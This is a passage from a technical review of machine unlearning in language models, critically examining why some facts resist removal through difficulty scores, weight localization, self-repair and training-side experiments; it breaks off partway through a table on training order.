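Some of the differences are also small. The percentages are all consistent with groups of 75 facts. If the groups were that size, the gap for the edge from MLP 10 to the output is six facts, well within ordinary sampling error. The larger gaps would be harder to explain by chance in a single comparison, but the team picked the most extreme cases from a very large number of edges, and even two random groups of facts would differ noticeably on a few of them. Repeating the comparison on new facts would show which differences are real.

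The claim about longer paths doesn't follow from these frequencies. An edge from MLP 9 to the output skips the remaining layers, so a path that uses it could be shorter than one that passes through every layer. Information about an easy fact also has to reach the output, through edges that aren't among the examples. Comparing path lengths would require tracing complete paths from the input to the output.

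The claim that hard facts have diffuse circuits has a similar problem. The evidence is a histogram of how many facts use each edge. The easy group relies more on a few popular edges, while the hard group has a flatter distribution, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the histogram measures how much the facts in a group share edges, and a single fact's circuit could be compact in either group. Suppose each of ten facts depends on five edges. If they all use the same five, each of those edges has ten uses. If they share none, 50 edges have one use each, so the distribution is flatter even though every circuit still has only five edges.

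Cheng and colleagues argue that the hard set resists unlearning because a diffuse circuit takes many coordinated changes to break. Another possibility is that the hard facts have compact but unrelated circuits, so breaking one does little to the others. Difficulty would then depend partly on the set, and a hard fact might be no harder than an easy one to unlearn alone. The published comparisons unlearn whole sets, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

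### Whether the circuit explains the resistance

Cheng and colleagues chose the facts behind the reference circuits by the outcome of unlearning. CUD therefore works like a classifier that assigns each new case to the closer of two labeled groups. This is a reasonable way to make predictions if the test cases are new, but the team doesn't say whether they excluded the reference facts from the easy and hard sets used to test the score. A reference fact's own circuit is part of the average it is compared with, so the fact would tend to score as its label predicts. If the test sets included many such facts, the gap in efficacy between them would partly reflect how the reference facts were selected.

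The results don't include a comparison with simpler classifiers, either. The team could have built a score the same way from the wording of each question, the similarity of sentence embeddings, or the model's loss on the answer before unlearning. If one of these separated the sets as well as CUD did, the circuits would add little to the prediction.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether text length or wording could explain CUD scores. The scores' correlation with length was −0.02, so CUD doesn't simply measure length. They also found no common topic among the most frequent words and two-word phrases in either the easy or the hard group, and concluded that wording doesn't drive the score.

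The most frequent phrases among the hard facts are mostly authors' names. "Ji Yeon" and "Kalkidan Abera" each appear 20 times and "Hina Ameen" 17 times, in a dataset with 20 questions per author. The hard facts may therefore come largely from a few authors.

The questions about those authors may not all have been hard, since "Ji Yeon" also appears nine times among the easy facts. The total of 29 is more than the number of questions about one author, so either the groups overlap or the team counted a name again when it appeared in both a question and its answer. But even if each name appeared twice per question-answer pair, the three authors would supply about 28 hard facts, compared with about 11 in a random group of 75 facts from the default set's 20 authors.

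Clustering by author would cause two problems. Questions about the same person share a name, so their circuits probably share the edges that process it. CUD could then rate a new question as hard mainly because it concerns an author whose other questions are hard. The facts would also not be independent, so the very small p-values that Cheng and colleagues report for the difference between the sets would overstate the evidence. Building the reference circuits from some authors and testing CUD only on others would address both problems.

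The experiments also don't control for overlap with the retain set or for how strongly the model had memorized each fact. On average, unlearning the hard set damaged retained knowledge more, which the team suggests is because the hard facts are more entangled with the rest of the model. But overlap between the texts could produce both the circuit pattern and the resistance. In that case, overlap might protect a fact through the circuit, or the circuit might be a side effect. Statistical controls could narrow down the possibilities.

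Better prediction wouldn't show that the circuit causes the resistance. Showing this would require an experiment that changes how the model produces a fact without changing the training data, then tests whether the fact becomes easier to remove. Cheng and colleagues measured circuits but didn't alter them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) comes closer because it confines the unlearning update to particular components and compares the results.

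### Adding noise to the weights

The other score, MRD, measures how much small random changes to all of a model's weights move the probability of a text. It doesn't require any circuits or reference facts. In *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team that questioned recovery tests) base MRD on an analogy with mild brain injuries, which tend to disrupt recent memories more than long-established ones. If the probability hardly moves, they expect the text to be hard to unlearn.

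Let $P_t(\theta)$ be the log probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text's $t$-th token, after reading the tokens before it. The random change $\delta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{MRD}(x;\theta)=\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

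A low value means hard to unlearn. In the main experiments, the team estimated the average from 200 random changes.

The first experiment showed that some texts are harder to unlearn than others. It combined randomly chosen TOFU samples into 300 composite texts of 40 samples each and unlearned every composite until it met a stopping rule. The average size of the change to the weights varied noticeably between composites. NPO usually left the model in better condition than GradDiff did, but for some forget sets GradDiff did better. Testing only one forget set could therefore lead researchers to recommend the wrong algorithm.

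To test MRD itself, they unlearned ten samples from TOFU and ten from WMDP, one at a time, with several algorithms. Samples with low MRD took more updates to unlearn, and the order of difficulty was roughly the same across algorithms. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' comparison of sets, this experiment tests individual samples, but ten per benchmark is very few.

The experiment also measured difficulty by the number of updates rather than by damage to retained knowledge. A text counted as forgotten once two measures of verbatim memory fell below the starting model's average over all the samples. Every text had the same threshold, so strongly memorized texts started further above it. MRD could have predicted this difference in starting points without showing how the model's internals make a text hard to unlearn.

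The team also used MRD to order the samples so that algorithms unlearned the easier ones first. On TOFU, averaged over four algorithms, this improved forgetting by 1.1 percentage points and retained performance by 2.7 points. Most of the gain in retained performance came from gradient ascent, which rose from 0.545 to 0.614, while GradDiff gained less than a point. These results support the training schedule more than the score. A control using the same schedule with shuffled MRD values would show whether the ranking mattered.

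Feng and colleagues then asked what kinds of text have low MRD. They sorted TOFU samples by four properties and calculated MRD for 40 of them.

| Property of the text | MRD when low | MRD when high |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Use of rare words | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Probability before unlearning | 0.35 | 0.77 |

In the first row, frequent texts have lower MRD and should be harder to unlearn, which agrees with Krishnan and colleagues. This would also connect the two explanations, since a property of the data would be affecting a measurable property of the model. But TOFU doesn't repeat some question-answer pairs more than others, so "frequency" here probably means common phrasing rather than repeated facts. The example of a frequent text is "Samir Khoury was born in Amman, Jordan."

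Text length could also explain some of these differences. The formula adds up the changes for all the tokens without dividing by their number, although Feng and colleagues describe the score as adjusting for length. A text with twice as many tokens of the same kind will therefore have about twice the MRD and look easier to unlearn. Their examples of complex and infrequent texts are much longer than the short sentences they use as examples of simple and frequent texts.

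The last row contradicts the paper's text, which states that texts with a high initial probability have lower MRD and resist unlearning more. The formula suggests that the table is right. Suppose a random change alters the raw score behind a token by a small fixed amount. If the token's probability is $p$, its log probability changes in proportion to $1-p$, and MRD then divides this by the size of $\log p$:

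$$\text{relative change}\;\propto\;\frac{1-p}{|\log p|}$$

This ratio is 0.39 when $p$ is 0.1, 0.72 when $p$ is 0.5 and nearly 1 when $p$ is 0.99. Confident answers therefore tend to have higher MRD and to look easier to forget. The paper's mistake seems to come from treating $P_t$ as positive, as its proof does explicitly, although the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Gradient ascent also starts slowly on answers the model is very sure of, which an earlier section considered as an explanation for resistance, but the division cancels this effect.

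### Curvature or gradient

Feng and colleagues offer a theorem to explain what MRD measures. A small random change to the weights affects $P_t$ in two ways. The first depends on the gradient, or slope, and the second on the curvature. Random changes are as likely to go up the slope as down it, so the first effect averages to zero. That leaves

$$\text{MRD}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Tr}(H_t)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

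where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $P_t$, and its trace, $\text{Tr}(H_t)$, adds up the curvature over all the weights. On this account, a text is hard to unlearn if its probability sits on a flat part of the surface. The paper's discussion confuses matters by stating that higher curvature makes a model less sensitive to changes in its weights, which is the reverse of what the definition requires.

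The definition averages the effects of the random changes and then takes the absolute value, but the team's algorithm takes the absolute value of each effect before averaging, so upward and downward movements don't cancel. If two random changes move the sum by 0.5 and −0.5, the definition gives 0 and the algorithm gives 0.5. When the changes to the weights are small, the algorithm's result will usually depend mostly on the gradient, unless the gradient is close to zero or the curvature is very large.

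MRD could still predict how many updates a text needs. Gradient ascent moves the weights along the gradient, so a text with a small gradient will change slowly at first. But MRD would then be an indirect measure of the gradient's size, which researchers can calculate exactly in one backward pass without adding noise. This would also replace the long-term memory explanation with a more ordinary one, based on the size of the algorithm's first steps.

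The analogy with brain injury has another weakness, because unlearning moves the weights in the direction that most affects the forget set, rather than at random. In a model with seven billion weights, only about 1/84,000 of the length of a typical random change lies along any particular direction. A fact could therefore survive a lot of random noise and still disappear after a small step in the direction unlearning takes.

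### Where the two scores disagree

Cheng and colleagues calculated both scores for all the TOFU samples. They give the range of MRD as 0 to 2 and convert it to $1-\text{MRD}/2$, so that higher values mean a sample is harder to unlearn, as with CUD. They found a correlation of −0.27 between the converted score and CUD, which they call weak, and conclude that the two scores capture different kinds of difficulty.

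The correlation between CUD and MRD is negative, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it. If both scores rise with difficulty, facts that are harder by CUD tend to be slightly easier by MRD. Two good measures of the same resistance should correlate positively, even if both are noisy. Either at least one of the scores is a poor guide to resistance on these facts, or they predict different outcomes, such as the number of updates an algorithm needs and how much of an answer survives a fixed number of updates.

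However, the comparison may have used the original MRD scale instead of the converted one. Cheng and colleagues write that MRD gives many samples very small scores and so classifies most of them as hard to forget, but small values mean "hard" on the original scale and "easy" after the conversion. If the original scale was used by mistake, the correlation of −0.27 would be weak agreement instead of weak disagreement. Either way, one score would account for only about 7% of the variation in the other, assuming this is an ordinary linear correlation.

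If the disagreement is real, the model's initial confidence may explain it. CUD's hard reference facts are those whose answers remain probable after unlearning, and the model was probably very confident in many of those answers beforehand. MRD tends to rate such answers as easy because it divides by their log probability. The same fact could then score as hard on CUD and easy on MRD without any difference in how the model stores it.

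Cheng and colleagues also argue that MRD is meaningful only if researchers keep recalculating it during unlearning, and that CUD has the advantage of working before unlearning starts. Feng and colleagues do update MRD periodically when they use it to schedule training, because the weights keep changing. But MRD's definition also allows an auditor to calculate it once on the original model, without any earlier unlearning runs. If MRD predicted resistance as well as CUD does, it would be considerably more practical.

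Nobody has yet compared whether CUD or MRD is better at finding the facts that are harder to unlearn. Cheng and colleagues selected forget sets with CUD but not with MRD. They also didn't report how CUD relates to the probability the model gave each answer before unlearning. If that probability predicted resistance as well as either score, an auditor could use it without extracting a circuit or adding noise to the weights.

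## Where facts are stored and whether the model protects them

A circuit shows which connections a model uses to produce a fact. A related idea is that particular weights store the fact, and it may survive unlearning because the algorithm mostly changes other weights. If so, finding the right weights first, a step called localization, should make resistant facts easier to remove. But this would explain why a country's capital is harder to unlearn than an obscure person's employer only if the algorithm missed the right weights more often for the capital.

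### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers first tested this idea on model editing, which replaces a fact in the model with a false one. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes one weight matrix in a single MLP layer. Its developers chose the layer with the help of causal tracing, which starts by adding random noise to the subject of a prompt. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at one layer, or a few neighboring ones, and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

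$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A value near 1 means that those activations carry most of the information about the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing effects with the success of ROME on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

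ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But this also means ROME could override a fact at layers where tracing found little sign of it. They also tried four variants of the task, including one that erases the fact. Tracing was most closely related to success in a variant designed to resemble tracing, and even there the choice of layer mattered much more.

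An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, so the old fact may still be in the weights. These results therefore show that localization is a poor guide to changing a model's answer, but it could be a better guide to removing a fact.

### Unlearning with the wrong weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, brought the question to unlearning. (They are a different team from the one that proposed the Unlearning Depth Score.) They focused on the second weight matrix of each MLP, which many researchers think holds factual content. The MLP's output is

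$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $m_i$ is an activation that depends on the input and $v_i$, called a value vector, is a row of that matrix.

They first used three published localization methods to rank value vectors by their relevance to a TOFU forget set, then ran NPO on only the top 10% and, as a baseline, on a random 10%. When general usefulness had fallen by 5%, the random choice had brought the model closer to the retrained reference than any of the three methods had, for both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

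The methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors, so the team built models in which the right ones were known:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, which gave them a retrained reference.
2. They chose 10% of its value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set by updating either those same vectors (the "oracle" condition) or a different random 10%.

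There were 16 comparisons, one for each combination of four unlearning algorithms, two models and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention. The oracle's average was better in nine and worse in seven, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but a large one would probably have shown up.

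Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on updating a fixed set of weights. In the random condition, however, the algorithm didn't change the vectors that stored the forget set. Changes elsewhere cancelled those vectors' effect on the output. The team measured only outputs and didn't retrain the models to see whether the facts came back, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can suppress facts by changing parameters other than the ones that store them, but not whether it can remove facts that way.

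### Looking up a fact and extracting it

Phillip Guo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that which weights are edited matters a great deal when tests go beyond the original prompt. They built on earlier research that divides factual recall into stages. In the lookup stage, when a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in its early layers add information about the athlete's sport to the representation of the name. In the extraction stage, later components carry that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

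Causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the answer, and in these experiments they often ranked components involved in extraction highly. To find the lookup stage, the team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. They selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, such as layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B.

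They then unlearned the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport.

| Components updated | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 77% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0% | 11% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 28% |
| All components | 0% | 20% |

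Unlearning guided by attribution patching looked perfect on the original prompt, but the model still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly. The update had probably disabled one way of extracting the sport, while those questions used another.

The lookup MLPs gave the best result, but updating all components did nearly as well. The multiple-choice test offered four sports, so guessing would score 25%. The correct answer was "basketball" for all the forgotten athletes, so a model that had learned to avoid that word could score below 25% without losing the underlying fact. The team tuned settings such as the learning rate for the lookup MLPs, causal tracing and the unrestricted update, then reused those values for the other conditions. Random components may have failed on the original prompt because the learning rate didn't suit them.

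A second experiment avoided the shared answer. Guo and colleagues edited the model to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong sport, retrained it on the true sports of half of them, and tested it on the other half. Retraining restored up to 63% of the original accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But according to the paper's appendix, unrestricted updates and updates to random components performed comparably to lookup edits on this test. Editing the lookup MLPs had a clearer advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than with the other methods.

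These experiments are strong evidence that targeting components by their effect on the output can make removal less robust. They are weaker evidence that targeting the lookup stage works better than no targeting, because that result depends on the test.

### How both results can be true

A model with only two weights shows how an algorithm can eliminate an answer and leave the stored fact nearly intact. Let $w_1$ store the fact, let $w_2$ carry it to the output, and let the score of the right answer be $s=w_1w_2$. Suppose that $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1$ before unlearning. If the algorithm lowers $s$ by following the gradient in very small steps, each weight falls at a rate set by the other:

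$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=-w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=-w_1$$

The quantity $w_1^2-w_2^2$ then stays at its starting value of 8. When the score reaches zero, $w_2$ is 0 and $w_1$ is $\sqrt 8\approx 2.83$, so 94% of the stored value remains. A little more training would bring the answer back, because the gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$. If several facts shared $w_2$, retraining on some could bring back the others.

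An algorithm that could change only $w_2$ would leave all of $w_1$ in place, as in the random condition of Lee and colleagues. An algorithm that could change only $w_1$ would have to erase the fact. Both would produce the same output, so we could distinguish them by retraining the model but not by testing its outputs.

The outcome depends on the starting values. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$, the algorithm would erase the stored value and leave the output weight mostly intact. With $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 1$, more than 99% of the stored value would remain. So if repetition in training strengthens the weights that store a fact more than those that carry it to the output, the same algorithm could erase a rare fact but only suppress a common one. Real models have billions of weights, and none of these experiments tested this possibility.

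In practice, researchers don't know which weights correspond to $w_1$. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies "concept vectors", parameter vectors that appear to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them when the model ran. Directly deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge. This is good evidence that the vectors matter, but other weights could store part of the same knowledge.

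Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out a circularity in using such results to judge localization. If researchers use one attribution method to decide where a fact is stored, then score a second method by how often it picks the same weights, a high score shows that the two methods agree, but both could be wrong. One of Guo's tests has the same problem. Probes found less of the original knowledge in the early layers after edits to the lookup MLPs, but the team had also used probes to choose those MLPs. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have this problem.

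### Facts written into known weights

Boglioni and colleagues avoided the circularity by deciding where to store facts before the model learned them. They took 1,200 invented people from PANORAMA, a collection of synthetic profiles, articles and posts, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks.

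They then continued the training of two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change every weight. For text about group $g$, the update was, in simplified form,

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,m_i^{(g)}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 if weight $i$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The models kept about the same general ability as before. They memorized less than models trained without the restriction, and when the team gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, they memorized too little to be useful.

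The team drew the people to forget from three groups and the people to retain from the other three. For each of four details (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's license number), it selected 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The model could recite all of these people's details.

To measure precision, the researchers gave each weight a score based on how unlearning had changed it. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scored higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside them. A value of 0.5 means the algorithm didn't distinguish between the two kinds of weight, and 1 means perfect targeting. They tried several scores and reported the most favorable one for each method.

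They tested SimNPO and two methods that target specific parts of the model. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits selected MLP layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the forget and retain data diverge. They also built OracleGrad, which restricts GradDiff to the weights of the forget groups. The table gives results for email addresses in the smaller model. The memorization columns show the share of answer tokens that the model still ranked first, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

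| Method | Precision | Forget set memorized | Retain set memorized | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 points |

OracleGrad's precision is high by construction. The more interesting result is that such a simple algorithm removed nearly all of the targeted addresses while barely lowering the MMLU score. In the larger model, OracleGrad left 1.6% of the forget set memorized and lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points, while SimNPO left 9.8% and lowered it by 28.8. OracleGrad did worse than SimNPO on phone numbers, leaving 6.3% memorized in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one, compared with 1.7% and 1.1% for SimNPO.

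The team also tested whether the facts would return. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted it 200 times for each forgotten person and counted the people whose details leaked at least once. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. SimNPO and OracleGrad did equally well on phone and license numbers.

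This supports the idea that imprecise targeting leaves facts in the weights, but OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss as well as in the weights it can change. Boglioni and colleagues don't report a run of GradDiff restricted to a random set of weights of the same size. Lee and colleagues included such a control and found no difference in outputs, but they didn't test whether the facts could be recovered. An experiment with both the control and a recovery test would show how much of OracleGrad's robustness comes from knowing where the facts are stored.

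The low precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex also partly reflects LACUNA's design. Both methods choose whole layers or modules, while LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random throughout the model, so no layer or module is a better target than another. Measuring precision only within the components each method could edit didn't improve it. Still, such methods might do better on natural facts if a model stores those in particular layers.

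### Imprecise targeting and differences between facts

Measured precision doesn't explain why some facts resist unlearning more than others, though imprecise targeting could make unlearning less effective in general. In the smaller model, SimNPO's precision was 0.515 or 0.516 for all four kinds of detail, yet the share of the forget set that remained memorized was 17.7% for email addresses, 6.8% for birth cities, 1.7% for phone numbers and 0.9% for license numbers. Precision is averaged over so many weights, however, that it could hide a difference in the few that matter most.

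Some individual profiles also leaked after both SimNPO and OracleGrad. In one comparison of license numbers, exactly the same profiles leaked after both methods, although this may have involved very few people. Boglioni and colleagues call such profiles "stubborn" and suggest that they are hard to unlearn in themselves. If so, poor targeting can't be the reason, because OracleGrad could change only weights assigned to the forget groups.

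The model may have guessed some of the leaked email addresses, since an address often follows from a person's name and the model gets 200 chances to guess each one. The team doesn't report how often a model that had never seen the profiles would produce the right address. Guessing is much less likely to explain the leaked license numbers.

LACUNA also gives OracleGrad an advantage that it might not have with naturally learned facts. Facts about the people to forget and the people to retain are stored in separate weights, so the algorithm can erase one set without directly changing the weights that hold the other. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, and the fact of a country's capital may share many weights with other facts about that country. Knowing exactly which weights store the capital would then not tell an engineer how to erase it without damaging those other facts.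 The team acknowledges that dense models may not store memories in specific weights, and suggests confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

### What "protect" could mean

Cheng and colleagues write that mechanisms inside the model "protect" memorized information. A fact can resist unlearning passively, though the word "protect" could suggest that the model responds to the attempt. If a model stores a fact in two places, breaking one leaves the other. If a fact shares weights with knowledge the model should keep, an engineer who limits the damage to that knowledge also has to limit the forgetting.

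The retain loss can also pull the weights back toward their original values, as in Chang and Khanna's theory. This pull comes from the unlearning algorithm and disappears if the engineer removes the retain loss. If a fact resists unlearning only when the retain loss is present, that resistance doesn't show that the model has its own mechanism for protecting the fact.

Compensation differs from passive backup because other components change what they do after the damage. It is measured by $d-t$, where $d$ is a component's own contribution to the score of the right answer and $t$ is the amount the score falls when researchers remove that component. Suppose two components contribute 4 and 3, for a total of 7. If removing the first lowers the score to 3, then $d$ and $t$ are both 4, so the compensation is zero and the second component was only a passive backup. If the second component's contribution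 instead rises to 6, the score falls by only 1 and the compensation is 3.

When part of a model is disabled, another part may compensate, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer in language models recalling facts and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have led the models to develop self-repair.

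McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers normally push down the model's most probable answer. If damage to an earlier layer makes the right answer less probable, the late layers may push it down less, which offsets some of the loss. This could look like repair even if the model has no second copy of the fact.

Later studies, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), continued this work. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect that occurs even in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families examined, including Llama 3 and OLMo, each layer in much of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. For example, if a layer adds 10 units and the next removes 3, the total is 7. If unlearning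 halves the first layer's contribution to 5 and the reversal shrinks to 1.5, the total falls by 3.5 units instead of 5. The second layer reduces the loss this way without storing a spare copy of the fact.

Patrawala and colleagues distinguish this effect from self-repair, which appears only after researchers disable part of the model. The effect is more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary English words such as "sustainability", so it could reduce damage to some kinds of facts more than others. They didn't test its effect on unlearning.

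Self-repair may also matter less for unlearning than its name suggests. Algorithms such as GradDiff and NPO calculate their loss from the model's final output, after any compensation. If a backup component keeps the answer probable, the loss will reflect that, and the algorithm can then change the backup too. Unlearning might take more steps or do more damage as a result, but the backup wouldn't make the fact permanent. Self-repair could be a bigger obstacle for methods that edit a single component.

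None of the experiments described here tests whether facts that receive more self-repair survive unlearning better, so they provide no evidence that self-repair determines which facts survive. If a model compensated equally for damage to every fact, self-repair could make unlearning harder overall without making a fact about a capital more resistant than one about an employer.

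## Same data, different models

Within a single model, a common fact and a rare one differ in many ways besides how often they appear in the training data. A more direct test of the data-side explanation is to train several models on the same examples, make each unlearn the same material, and compare the results. If the examples alone determine resistance, the results shouldn't depend on the model.

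### Separating biology from other knowledge

Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The models differed in how separately they represented biology, which makes up about 3.7% of the text. To control this, the team used selective gradient masking, a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) originally designed in *Beyond Data Filtering* to gather dangerous knowledge into a small group of weights that developers could delete after training.

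The method reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer for biology. It then treats the training text in three ways:

- On biology articles, the model runs normally, but only the reserved weights change.
- On a random 10% of the other articles, the method sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to do without them.
- On the remaining articles, training is ordinary and every weight can change.

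LACUNA also masks updates, but to control where a model stores facts about particular people. Wybitul and colleagues varied only how long the masking lasted, from 0% to 100% of the training steps in increments of 20 percentage points. The 40% model, for example, trained normally for the first 60% of its steps and with masking for the rest. The researchers didn't delete the reserved weights or give the unlearning algorithms any information about them.

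The masked steps come at the end because scattering them would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages. Once some weights specialize in a topic, unlabeled text on that topic also tends to update them. Shilov and colleagues saw this in models trained on stories in English and Spanish, where unlabeled Spanish text mostly updated the weights reserved for Spanish.

To check that the masking had worked, Wybitul and colleagues compared the models' final-layer representations of biology and other articles, using three measures that included Zhao's entanglement score. Biology moved away from the other topics on all three measures as masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, they measured the distance between two groups of articles that the masking treated alike: those on topics close to biology (medicine, chemistry and the environment) and those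 on everything else. This distance also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect that the reserved weights absorbed unlabeled biology in the first group.

They then ran RMU and two other unlearning methods on every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) gives the most weight to the words the model predicts most confidently, and includes a retain term. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their starting values. The team compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how much more damage unlearning had done by that point to the model without masking than to the models with the most separation.

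| Method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to topics close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

The results for WDR are uncertain because the error ranges overlap. With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the heavily masked ones, and the damage was so small for every model that even a fourfold difference had little practical effect. WDR may have shown a weaker effect because its loss doesn't use any biology text. It moves the weights in whatever directions the retained text allows, so no push to forget biology directly conflicts with a push to keep everything else.

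All six models were trained on the same articles, so neither word counts nor overlap between texts can explain why unlearning damaged some more than others. The cause has to be something the masking changed inside the model. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement may not be the only cause. Masking also concentrates biology in a few weights, which could make it easier to target. The model may also learn less biology, since fewer weights can be updated on those articles. The models had different losses before unlearning began, and raising the loss by 0.4 could do less damage to a model that had learned the subject less well.

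The experiment also measures damage to a whole field of knowledge, so it doesn't show whether any particular biological fact survived in one model and disappeared in another. The researchers didn't retrain the models to see what came back. Shilov and colleagues did run a recovery test in their own experiment with the same kind of model and text. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model had to be trained on 92 million tokens of biology text to return to its baseline loss, about as many as models trained on Wikipedia without the biology articles needed (85 to 92 million). A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. This suggests that training can prepare a model for much deeper removal, but the comparison changes both the model and the removal method.

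### Changing only the random seed

Wybitul and colleagues repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds, but trained only one model at each level of masking. Training also involves chance, because the seed sets the initial weights and shuffles the data. To see how much this matters, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained the same image classifier 75 times on the same photographs, changing only the seed. They then ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained model, and split the variance of the results into two parts:

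$$\sigma^2_{\text{overall}}=\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$$

The first part is the variation between trained models, and the second is the variation between unlearning runs on the same model.

When the classifiers had to forget a whole class of photographs, the training seed usually affected the results more than the unlearning seed did. The most extreme case was selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. The team's corrected version involves no randomness, so it always gives the same result on the same model. But across the 75 models, accuracy on the forgotten class had an average variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The researchers hadn't retuned the method after correcting it, so a tuned version might vary less. For UNSIR, a noise-based method, the variance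 was 39 between trained models and 23 between unlearning runs.

The training seed sometimes mattered less than the unlearning run. When the classifiers had to forget a subcategory of a broad class, the results of random relabeling varied much more between unlearning runs (43) than between trained models (7). Lanyon and colleagues report that the training seed also affected unlearning in a search-ranking system and in a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on TOFU.

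This variation makes it harder to judge the Wikipedia experiment. With WGA, the three models with the most masking did better than the other three. If the six models were ranked by chance, this would happen one time in 20. The size of the gap makes chance a less likely explanation, but the other two methods add less support than they seem to, because they started from the same six models. Training several models at each level of masking would show whether the gap was due to masking or chance.

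All 75 classifiers saw the same photographs in each class the same number of times, but the same unlearning method could leave much more knowledge in some classifiers than in others. The seed affects both the initial weights and the order of the photographs, however, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Changing the order

Yu and colleagues varied only the order in which models learned four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, math problems, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. The models later had to unlearn the refusals. Because a refusal is a style of response rather than a fact, the experiment is useful here only as a test of order.

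The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it. The table gives the scores for the one-billion-parameter Llama model after gradient ascent. It also gives the change in the log probability of the model's TOFU answers, as a measure of damage.

| Position of the refusals in training | Forget score | Change in TOFU answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.893 | 1.705 |
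| Second | 5.341 | 1.270 |
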